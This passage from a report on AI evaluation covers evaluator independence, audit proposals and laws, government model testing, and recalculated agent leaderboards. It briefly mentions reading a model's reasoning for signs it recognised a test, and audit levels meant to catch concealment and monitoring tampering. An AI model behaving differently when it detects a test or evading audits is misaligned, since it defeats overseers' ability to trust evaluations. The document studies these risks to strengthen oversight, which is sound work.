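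Supporters can also point out that METR has published disagreements with Anthropic and told readers when redactions mattered, which a captured evaluator would be less likely to do. These examples show that evaluators who depend on a developer for access sometimes still criticise it. They don't show how often evaluators soften their judgements, because readers see only the published version.

### Why access rarely produces a ranking

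Access of this kind could make public rankings more trustworthy. An evaluator could search a developer's training data for benchmark tasks, while outsiders have to infer contamination from indirect evidence. It could also check that a developer had not replaced a model under the same name, as HAL's team found some companies doing, and read the model's unedited reasoning for signs that it had recognised a test. The evaluator could publish a simple verdict on each point without revealing the confidential material behind it.

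Comparing the developers' strongest unreleased models is much harder. A fair comparison would need the same tasks, similar scaffolds and budgets, and every company's permission to publish its score. The current agreements are separate and cover different work. METR, for example, is studying one large training run at OpenAI and has reviewed risk reports at Anthropic, so its findings on the two companies cannot be compared in one table. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

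Developers also have reasons to avoid a comparison. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping its competitors, and a detailed table of unreleased models could help them in the same way. A right to withdraw makes the problem worse. Suppose four developers take a confidential test and each can withdraw before publication. The developer in last place has a reason to withdraw. The third-place developer is then last and has the same reason, and the table could shrink until only the winner wants it published.

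METR's May report brought four developers into one project, but METR tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". None of the 14 posts from 2026 on its updates page ranks developers, and eight assess a single developer or one of its models.

METR publishes one well-known comparison, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates the length of task each model can complete with a given chance of success, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR can rank the models because it can give those from different developers a common set of tasks and report the results on one scale. Ranking the models that companies keep to themselves in the same way would require every company to agree to take part, or someone with the power to make them.

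## The case for audits required by law and testing by governments

Anthropic can end METR's access, and OpenAI picked its own four assessors. Supporters of compulsory audits argue that an evaluator the developer can dismiss is not independent, however honest its staff are. They want the law to require audits, and they want someone other than the developer to set the rules for choosing the auditor. Some also want governments to test models directly.

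*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and that some financial audits before the 2008 crisis were little more than rubber stamps. After the scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could repeat audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

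Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 because he believes AI companies shouldn't assess their own work, Fortune (2026) reported. AVERI also has ties to the industry, because part of the $7.5 million it raised came from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

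Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks or months, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
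| AAL-2, moderate | Key systems for several months, with safeguards removed; samples of training logs; staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, records and relevant staff, over several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
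| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, with several teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could say they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the reader assumes the company will cheat, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

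Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice, though Apollo's four months at OpenAI, with access to training data and approved employees, look closer to AAL-2. The two highest levels were not yet feasible.

They also want auditors to examine a whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead. An auditor might find that a company's best-known product is well controlled and never see a riskier model that only its staff use. A new tool or a relaxed filter can make an earlier result out of date, so certificates should lapse after any important change.

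Of the four audit levels, AAL-2 would be the most useful to readers of rankings in the near term. The auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's tests, which could expose selective results in a system card, and check that the model tested is the one customers get. A higher level means only that the audit was more thorough, so a company with an AAL-3 audit could have much worse safeguards than one with an AAL-1 audit.

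The proposal is less settled on how auditors should be paid. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their fees. There are few frontier developers to audit, and an AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each. At AAL-3, the payment must come from someone other than the audited company, such as an insurer, a regulator's fund or an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well they work.

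### Licensed verifiers and legal protection

Another proposal would have governments set safety goals and license private groups, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether companies meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed an early version called "regulatory markets". Fathom, a non-profit, now promotes IVOs in state legislatures. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a scheme in which developers volunteer for verification and get a trusted seal and "legal clarity" in return.

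In practice, legal clarity has usually meant some protection from lawsuits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes certification in a particular area, such as children's safety, in exchange for protection from certain levels of liability. An early version of California's bill SB 813 gave certified developers a legal presumption in their favour, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under such a presumption, if a family sued because a certified chatbot harmed their child, the court would start by assuming that the developer had taken enough care, and the family would have to rebut that assumption.

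Supporters think this would attract money and talent to a field that badly needs both. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that governments cannot simply fund their own testers, because the necessary tests do not exist yet. METR, Apollo and Transluce are developing some of them but depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* states the main objection in its title. Suppose a strict verifier certifies 60% of applicants and a lenient one 95%, and both certificates give the same protection in court. A developer with doubtful safeguards would choose the lenient verifier, and the strict one would lose business. The government could revoke the lenient verifier's licence, but it would first have to notice the leniency, which is difficult when serious accidents are rare.

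The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by judging it badly. If an insurer put the annual chance of a $500 million claim at 1% when it was 2%, it would need about $5 million a year in premiums to cover its expected losses but would pay out an average of $10 million. This gives insurers a much better incentive to judge risk accurately than a fee gives verifiers. Insurance works less well for catastrophes that have never happened and could cause losses greater than an insurer's capital. Brundage and colleagues expect it to help mainly with the ordinary risks of using AI, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

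Brundage and colleagues also warn against giving companies broad legal protection in return for shallow audits. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user knowingly misused a model and even the best safeguards would not have prevented the misuse.

The laws passed so far are cautious. Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature later passed a Fathom-backed pilot. SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September, sets up a voluntary scheme. The provisions listed by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office do not include protection from lawsuits, without which developers have less reason to volunteer. A discussion draft in Congress would instead require outside checks for large developers, according to the software company Airia.

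### What Illinois, California and the EU require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

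The developer picks the auditor and may pay it. The Act's definition of independence is short:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may not make the payment, or its amount, depend on the result.

The auditor must also be competent and disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, but the Act does not prohibit those conflicts. It does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a model counts as one. It also does not mention investments by the developer's competitors, a gap that Bak-Coleman also found in AEF-1. The Act does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report.

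Illinois law therefore only partly meets the demand for an examiner that the developer cannot dismiss, because a developer can dismiss a particular auditor but must still be audited. The auditor also has a legal right, which Transluce lacks at OpenAI, to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. However, the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

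Each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor checks only whether the developer followed that framework and met the Act's other requirements, such as publishing certain information, so a developer that promises little could pass easily. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but it can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions, and state authorities receive the same redacted version.

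A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AVERI estimates that an AAL-2 audit also costs $1 million or more. An Illinois compliance audit may well cost less, but the fine alone is a weak deterrent for companies of this size, and bad publicity may matter more.

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's main frontier law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Latham & Watkins explain that it requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any.

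California has instead begun to regulate the auditors. AB 1405, which the governor signed together with SB 813, sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits the law covers. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters. This rule would have excluded the evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic during METR's October assessment, if it had applied to that work. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration.

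Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both bills and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared separate Californian standards while national and international ones were still being developed. A new proposal, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors inside major AI companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

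In the European Union, the duty comes from a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that sign must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market, if they can find qualified evaluators. In return, regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The exception for a shortage of evaluators is reasonable in a young field, but it leaves the search to the developer, which may not want to find one.

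### Governments as rankers

A government can pay for its own tests, and it doesn't need the developer's permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) compared it with American models on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

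CAISI ran DeepSeek on rented processors with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the setup worked. It gave the models similar scaffolds and budgets for agent tasks. It then fitted an item response model, as Epoch does for its index, but CAISI modeled individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and used the same slope for every task.

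| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Average of the other six benchmarks | 92% | 87% | 88% |
| CAISI's overall rating | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points, so it would solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek solves half. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was level with American models released two months earlier.

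Much of the disagreement comes from three tests. On the other six, DeepSeek was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI gave each field equal weight, and because cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, the three tests made up half of the total. If CAISI had weighted all nine benchmarks equally, the three would have made up a third. In a simple average of the scores, that change would cut Claude's lead over DeepSeek from 7.7 points to 4.8. The size of that lead therefore depends partly on how CAISI grouped its tests.

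CAISI built two of these three tests itself, and PortBench is not public. A commenter in an online discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, thought that DeepSeek was probably tuned for public benchmarks, but also offered the less charitable reading that the US government had found US models to be best on tests only it could run. A Chinese government tester might reach the opposite conclusion. The United States has commercial and military reasons to want its companies ahead, so the suspicion is fair even without evidence of misconduct.

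Several facts count against deliberate bias. CAISI committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks came from ARC Prize, not the government, and showed much the same gap as CAISI's own tests. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek cost less than a similarly capable American model on five of seven benchmarks. However, CAISI had evaluated earlier Chinese models, so it may have had some idea which tests Chinese models would do badly on, and committing to the tests in advance does not remove that kind of bias.

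Testing with another government may help. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which models try to turn 41 real software flaws into working attacks. Kimi never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

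Outsiders can use a public benchmark to repeat part of this comparison, but they could not easily repeat all of it, because the testers used versions of the American models that had their safeguards switched off and that the public cannot get. Britain is also a close American ally, so its participation reassures a Chinese reader less than a neutral country's would.

### A duty that would reach the rankers

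None of these rules requires anyone to audit a ranking. The Illinois duties apply to companies that train frontier models, and the EU code binds the developers that sign it. California's new laws define a covered audit as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so a leaderboard does not count as one. The Illinois ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the developer's own safety framework, so it would not cover a false claim to have the best coding agent.

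A law for rankers could borrow from these rules, but it would need several things they lack:

- A minimum income below which the duty does not apply. Even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost over seven times what HAL spent on all its runs, but less than 1% of Arena's annual income.
- Access to everything behind the table, including discarded votes, ungraded runs, old versions of the grading code and the results of every unreleased model.
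- A fresh calculation of the ranks from those records, with people regrading a sample of the results.
- Old and new scores for the same data whenever the ranker changes its method, so that the auditor can see whether paying customers gained.
- A full list of customers, investors, free model use and products of the ranker's own that appear in the table.
- An auditor that a public body assigns for a fixed term and pays from a levy on rankers, and that the ranker cannot dismiss.
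- A deadline for publishing the findings and correcting the ranking.

Such an auditor could inspect secret test questions without making them public, which would ease the conflict PeerBench's designers faced between keeping questions secret and letting others check them. It could also check whether a ranker had followed its own published rules.

An audit could not establish that the rules were right. For example, no auditing standard determines how to weight Arena's signals. A law could set the weights, but then the government would help decide which companies rank highest. Because a government may have favourites, the duty to be audited should also cover government testers, whose private tests are at least as hard for outsiders to check as Arena's private sessions. CAISI could start by letting a foreign institute run PortBench.

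## Do published ranks survive recalculation?

No law requires anyone to check a leaderboard, so the evidence on whether ranks hold up comes from researchers who chose to recalculate them. Some looked for mistakes in a ranker's records. Others accepted the records and changed a choice that could reasonably have been made differently, such as how strict the grader was. Nearly all of this work concerns open leaderboards, because only those publish the records it needs. It therefore mainly tests the university and non-profit approach. A ranker that sells nothing and publishes its code can still get the order wrong, even though it has little reason to distort it.

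The most detailed recalculation is Liu's audit of HAL and τ²-bench, a leaderboard of customer-service agents. τ²-bench succeeds τ-bench, which supplied HAL's airline test. Liu worked only from public files, without running any agents, and calculated every HAL figure a second time with separately written code.

### How half of one scaffold's conversations went ungraded

HAL ran the same models on the airline test with two scaffolds. Tool-Calling is specific to the test, while the Generalist is HAL's own scaffold for all kinds of tasks. The scaffold seemed to make a large difference. On HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, OpenAI's o4-mini with high reasoning effort ranks first with Tool-Calling, at 56%, and 24th out of 26 with the Generalist, at 18%. Across the nine models HAL tested with both scaffolds, the Generalist was 13 points behind on the 41 tasks (of 50) that involve the airline's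 database. A reader would probably conclude that general-purpose agents are much worse at customer service than specialised ones.

In fact the gap came from how the conversations ended:

1. A simulated customer asks the agent for help, for example to change a flight.
2. The agent looks up bookings and changes them in a copy of the airline's database.
3. The grader, which compares the database with the correct result, starts only when the conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human colleague or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.
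4. Tool-Calling's conversations nearly always ended in one of these ways, so the grader ran on 98% of them.
5. The Generalist works until it has finished, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually does not answer that message with the stop signal. Unless the agent had already transferred the customer, the grader never starts.
6. HAL's harness stores a score of zero for the ungraded conversation, exactly as it does for a failure.

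As a result, the grader ran on only 51% of the Generalist's conversations. To grade the rest, Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions in the same version of the test and applied the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's success rate on the 41 tasks, over all its runs, rose from 30% to 43%, while Tool-Calling's barely changed. For the nine models that HAL had tested with both scaffolds, the 13-point gap between the two scaffolds disappeared. The table shows five of these models.

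| Model | Tool-Calling, fully graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, fully graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, down from eight, but for five of those seven the gap is three points or less. With 40 to 82 Generalist conversations per model, gaps that small could easily be due to chance. Among the archive's 27 runs with either scaffold, full grading reverses the order of 48 of the 351 pairs, or about one in seven.

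Most of the Generalist's gain from the correction came on tasks where the database should stay unchanged, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. But Tool-Calling was already graded by the same rule, and the Generalist also improved on tasks that require a change to the database, from 28% to 33%. In 23 ungraded conversations on those tasks, the agent had solved the problem but HAL had recorded a failure. The corrected figures compare the two scaffolds fairly, but they are a poor measure of how often either one helps a customer.

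### Doubled costs and misattributed actions

A request to a model can pass through several layers of software, and HAL's logging tool sometimes recorded the same request in two of them. HAL then counted both entries when it added up the cost. In 70 of the 134 runs with logs, the reported cost was exactly double the true cost, while in 46 it was correct. HAL's page lists one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but it cost $74.99. Both are believable prices for 50 airline tasks, so nobody could have spotted the error from the table.

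HAL doubled only some of the costs, which can change the order of the agents by cost. An agent that cost $10 but is listed at $20 looks more expensive than one that cost $15. This error is particularly serious because HAL lists costs so that buyers can weigh them against accuracy. HAL's team had removed duplicate requests when it prepared the logs for its own analysis, but not in the code that calculated the costs.

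A third error affected the logs but not the scores. The grader carries out the right actions itself to work out the correct state of the database, and the software adds those actions to the list of actions the agent took. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed a complete and correct solution. This could mislead people who study the logs or train new models on them.

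The misplaced actions did show Liu which conversations the grader had processed. In the first report, in September 2026, Liu looked for them only at the end of each record and so missed 73 Generalist conversations with them in the middle. Liu later posted a correction.

### New grading code for old results

Benchmark maintainers often improve a grader after they have published scores. To keep old results comparable, τ²-bench lets people put saved conversations through the new grader. Liu tried this with four versions of the software and found three different outcomes:

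- **Banking:** The maintainers had corrected the grader, warned that scores were not comparable across versions and published tables from before and after. The change still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orders among 17 entries and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- **Airline:** A new release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. Its notes listed the changes but did not warn that they affected comparisons. Liu regraded 800 saved conversations, and 77 verdicts changed, some in each direction. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.
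- **Telecom:** The software misread how four files had been recorded and rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program gave warnings about individual steps, but it still printed a score.

Of these changes, only the one in banking affected the official ranking, and it was a real improvement. The telecom error was much larger but easier to notice, because most people would be suspicious of a score that fell from 99% to 17%. Few would question a four-place difference between two agents, even if the ranker had caused it by grading them with different versions of the software.

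### How the maintainers responded

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. HAL's team reproduced all of them from its own archive, added notices dated 5 October to the leaderboard, and replied to Liu on 7 October. The notices say that some costs are too high by varying amounts, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound and should not be compared directly with Tool-Calling's, and that anyone using the logs should first remove the grader's actions.

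Five weeks is a quick response, especially since the team had archived the project's code repository in July. But the team did not change the archived numbers. Someone who downloaded the logs before October, or copied a score into a paper, will not see the notices. Liu also reported problems to the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench, who had not replied by 3 November. A volunteer had written a fix for the telecom error, but they had not yet adopted it.

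### Near-ties at the top

A leaderboard without any such errors can still put agents in an order that its data do not support. Among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, Huang could not determine which entry was better in 39 of the 45 pairs. Five of the other six pairs had a clear winner, and the order of the sixth depended on how much weight each software project received. Weighting every project equally reversed the order of two of the entries. One had solved 79.2% of the tasks and the other 78.8%, but the second led by 78.0% to 76.8% after the weighting. Neither order is reliable, because the confidence intervals for the weighted scores overlap almost completely.

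The problem affects more than one benchmark. Huang compared four systems on τ²-bench and could not determine which ranked higher in any of the six pairs. On a benchmark for data-analysis agents, the order of 10 of the 28 pairs remained uncertain, though the same system stayed in first place when every dataset counted equally.

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, divided the top ten agents on three leaderboards into tiers. An agent starts a new tier only if it is significantly worse than the best agent in the current one. The top ten formed a single tier on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. They formed two tiers on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use. No two adjacent agents in the top ten differed significantly on any of the leaderboards.

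When Dong and colleagues applied the method to ten real entries about 5.7 points apart, it put each in its own tier, so this result was not because the method was too strict. In September 2024, SWE-bench's top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later they spanned only 3.6 points, and no two adjacent entries were more than 1.4 points apart.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the top agents on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 of its 500 tasks and all fail the same 51. They can differ only on the other 164, and two similar agents may disagree on far fewer. If agent A solves 29 tasks that agent B fails, and B solves 22 that A fails, A leads by 1.4 points. The paired method described earlier gives a standard error of about the same size, so the interval for A's lead runs from about −1.4 to +4.2 points.

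Chance variation between runs adds to the problem. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run. The upper figure is larger than the spread of scores in the top ten.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate, based on this kind of data, that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed because the standard error shrinks with the square root of that number. As with Toptal's benchmark, more runs would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

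A ranker can at least avoid implying an order it has not established. The leaderboard Kovuru and Jannu designed shows a range such as "1 to 3" when the votes can't settle the exact rank. Arena's rank spread serves the same purpose.

### A different grader or scoring rule

Some changes in method alter every agent's score without changing the order much. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from a different family of AI models gave scores about 11.5 points higher but put the agents in the same order. The agents' scores in that experiment were far enough apart that every difference was statistically clear.

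In Huang's analysis of 1,302 attempts by four web-browsing agents, the top-ranked agent depended on the grader. Human experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while an AI judge, GPT-4o mini, ranked GPT-4o first. OpenAI makes both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which raises a suspicion of favouritism, but a single case cannot confirm it.

The tests that grade programming tasks can also be too easy to pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These tests, designed to catch incorrect repairs that pass the original tests, cut the agents' scores by an average of 14.56 points. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, which means many agents changed rank.

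*SWE-ABS* treats these moves as a sign that the published ranks may not reflect the agents' true abilities. Dong and colleagues tested that idea on the top 30 agents. The stronger tests reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. But when the researchers deleted the same share of passes at random, about as many pairs reversed. For agents that close together, a reversal is therefore no evidence that the new order is better. The stronger tests were informative about larger groups, since they reduced the group tied for the lead from 23 agents to 5.

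Rankers also have to decide what to do with an attempt that produces no answer. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) looked at 50 popular software projects for training or testing AI models and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. Some counted such runs as wrong answers, and others silently left them out.

They then applied different rules to the same saved results:

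| Benchmark | Change of rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Ignore missing answers instead of counting them as failures | One scaffold's lead over another falls from 15.6 points to 13.3 |
| τ-bench | Grade the sequence of actions instead of the final database | Scores move by up to 16.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | Require a gold medal instead of a result above the median | The pass rate falls from 34.2% to 13.3% |

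The change in MLE-bench is less worrying than its size suggests, because a gold medal and an above-average result are obviously different achievements, and a reader who knows the rule can interpret either figure. The treatment of missing answers is easier to overlook. Masters and colleagues found much smaller effects, about 1 point or less, on two tests that ask for a single answer. Agents produce longer and more complicated records, so rankers have more such decisions to make.

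Some rules create ties by discarding information. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The grader measures the running time, checks that it is below a threshold and then throws the measurement away. Dong and colleagues propose a score that keeps it:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

*J* is the agent's result, *J_base* is a simple baseline and *J_ref* is an expert's result. The score ranges from 0 to 3, and an invalid solution gets 0. If the expert makes a program twice as fast, an agent that also doubles its speed scores 1 and an agent that makes it four times as fast scores 2. With a pass mark set at the expert's level, both agents would simply pass.

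Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks of this sort with four models. Three of the models tied on passes and failures, but on a task about investment portfolios, Claude Opus 5's program was typically 10.9 times as fast as the original, while the programs from the other two tied models were only 1.3 times as fast. With three attempts per task, these differences are better evidence about particular tasks than about the overall order. The remedy also works only for tasks with something to measure, which included 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and none of the 30 the researchers sampled from SWE-bench Verified.

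### When more tasks do not help

The usual advice for an uncertain ranking is to add tasks. Hardy and colleagues show when that fails. For a ranking of models considered apart from their scaffolds, they estimate reliability with this formula:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t·s))

*M* measures how much the models differ in general ability. *T* measures how much their relative performance varies across tasks, *S* how much it varies across scaffolds, and *E* the remaining variation. There are *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. Adding tasks reduces the terms that contain *t* but does not change *S/s*.

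Suppose M and S are both 1, T is 2 and E is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64. Using 500 tasks would raise it only to 0.66, and no number of tasks would raise it above 0.67. Running the original 50 tasks with four scaffolds would raise it to 0.77 and require a fifth as many runs as 500 tasks with two scaffolds.

HAL's benchmarks are much like this example. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by no more than about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, the web-browsing test, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because HAL used only two or three scaffolds per benchmark.

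Spreading tasks over several benchmarks is a more reliable way to find out which model is best at a wide range of work. With the same total number of tasks, nine benchmarks would give a projected reliability of 0.75, compared with 0.44 for one. HAL ranks fixed pairs of model and scaffold reliably, so a buyer who has already chosen a scaffold can look for the pair in the table.

A reliable ranking can still be wrong. If a grader always skips half of one scaffold's conversations, that scaffold will always rank low, and the formula for pairs will treat its low rank as a real difference. Finding that kind of mistake requires an audit like Liu's.

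### Fewer tasks, nearly the same order

If adding tasks often achieves little, a ranker may be able to save money by removing some. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, cannot show which of two agents is better. The information a task provides is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its pass rate. This value is 0.25 when half of the agents pass and 0.09 when nine in ten do.

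Ndzomga tested the idea on Terminal-Bench and seven of HAL's benchmarks. It was practical on seven of the eight, where it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.94, and the lowest was 0.87. Random selection did about as well on some benchmarks but much worse on others, with correlations as low as 0.54.

Ranks held up better than scores. In one test, Ndzomga chose a subset of tasks without using any agents that had a particular scaffold, then used the subset to predict how those agents would do on the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The predicted scores were much less accurate, with an *R*² of 0.65 (1 is perfect), compared with as high as 0.90 when the training data included other agents with the same scaffold. A new scaffold can raise or lower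 many agents' scores together, which makes the scores hard to predict but may not change the order.

Most pairs of agents in a long table are far apart, so a method can order 90% of pairs correctly and still be no help with the near-ties at the top. The method also requires a ranker to run five to ten agents on the full benchmark first, to find the tasks of middling difficulty. SciCode, a scientific programming test, had only four such tasks, too few to use. A large jump in agents' ability can also make the selected tasks too easy.

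Ndzomga estimates that shortened tests would typically save $447 per agent across six HAL benchmarks. The estimate uses HAL's published costs, some of which were double the true amount, so the real saving may be smaller. The shortened tests would have reproduced the Generalist's low rank, because Ndzomga judged them by how closely they matched the published results.

### Four cheap checks

Liu proposes publishing a few extra figures or labels beside each score. The harness already has the information, and each check would take only a few lines of code.

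| Check | What readers would see | Error it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of attempts graded | "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" | The Generalist's missing grades |
| Count costs from top-level log entries only, and report how much higher the total for all entries is | A ratio of exactly 2 | The doubled costs |
| Label every logged action with its author | Agent, simulated customer or grader | The grader's actions in agents' records |
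| Fix the grader version for each score, and publish every verdict that a new version changes | The version number and a list of changes | The airline and banking changes, which made old and new scores hard to compare |

For the telecom error, Liu adds that the program should stop if too many replayed steps no longer match the original record. Pinning the grader version would have let readers see which scores they could compare. It would not have kept Gemini 3 Flash in ninth place, and it shouldn't have, because the new grader was better. τ²-bench went further in its 2.0.0 release and put old and new results on separate pages.

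These checks would catch errors in running a test but not flaws in its design, such as a grading program that accepts a wrong repair. Masters and colleagues therefore want rankers to publish the complete record of each run, the scoring rule, and a list of anything the score leaves out. They acknowledge that a ranker could still choose the scoring rule that suits it best. Liu also suggests including a list of known errors in each archive, so that people who download the logs get the corrections too.

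### What openness made possible

Public records allowed one outsider to find four errors in two carefully maintained leaderboards in a few days, without paying for any runs. Other researchers could test the order of SWE-bench's leaders because its maintainers publish every entry's result on every task. These errors don't show that open rankings contain more mistakes than closed ones, which outsiders cannot check in the same way.

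HAL contained these errors despite its openness, and its paper had been public for about eleven months when Liu reported them. Rerunning HAL's published code would only have reproduced the wrong scores. In Liu's view, the errors do not change which generation of models is stronger, but a buyer choosing between HAL's two airline scaffolds could easily have picked the wrong one.

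## Does a high rank predict good work outside the test?

A buyer who picks the top agent on a leaderboard will use it on tasks that were not in the benchmark, so the rank needs to predict performance on those tasks, a property called predictive validity. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, the rank is of little help, even if the ranker is independent and calculated everything correctly.

A stable ranking can still fail to predict how well agents work outside the test. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 random tasks from each of HAL's benchmarks and ranked the models again. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all the tasks, at an estimated 82% lower cost. But they point out that this agreement is not evidence that the full ranking is valid.

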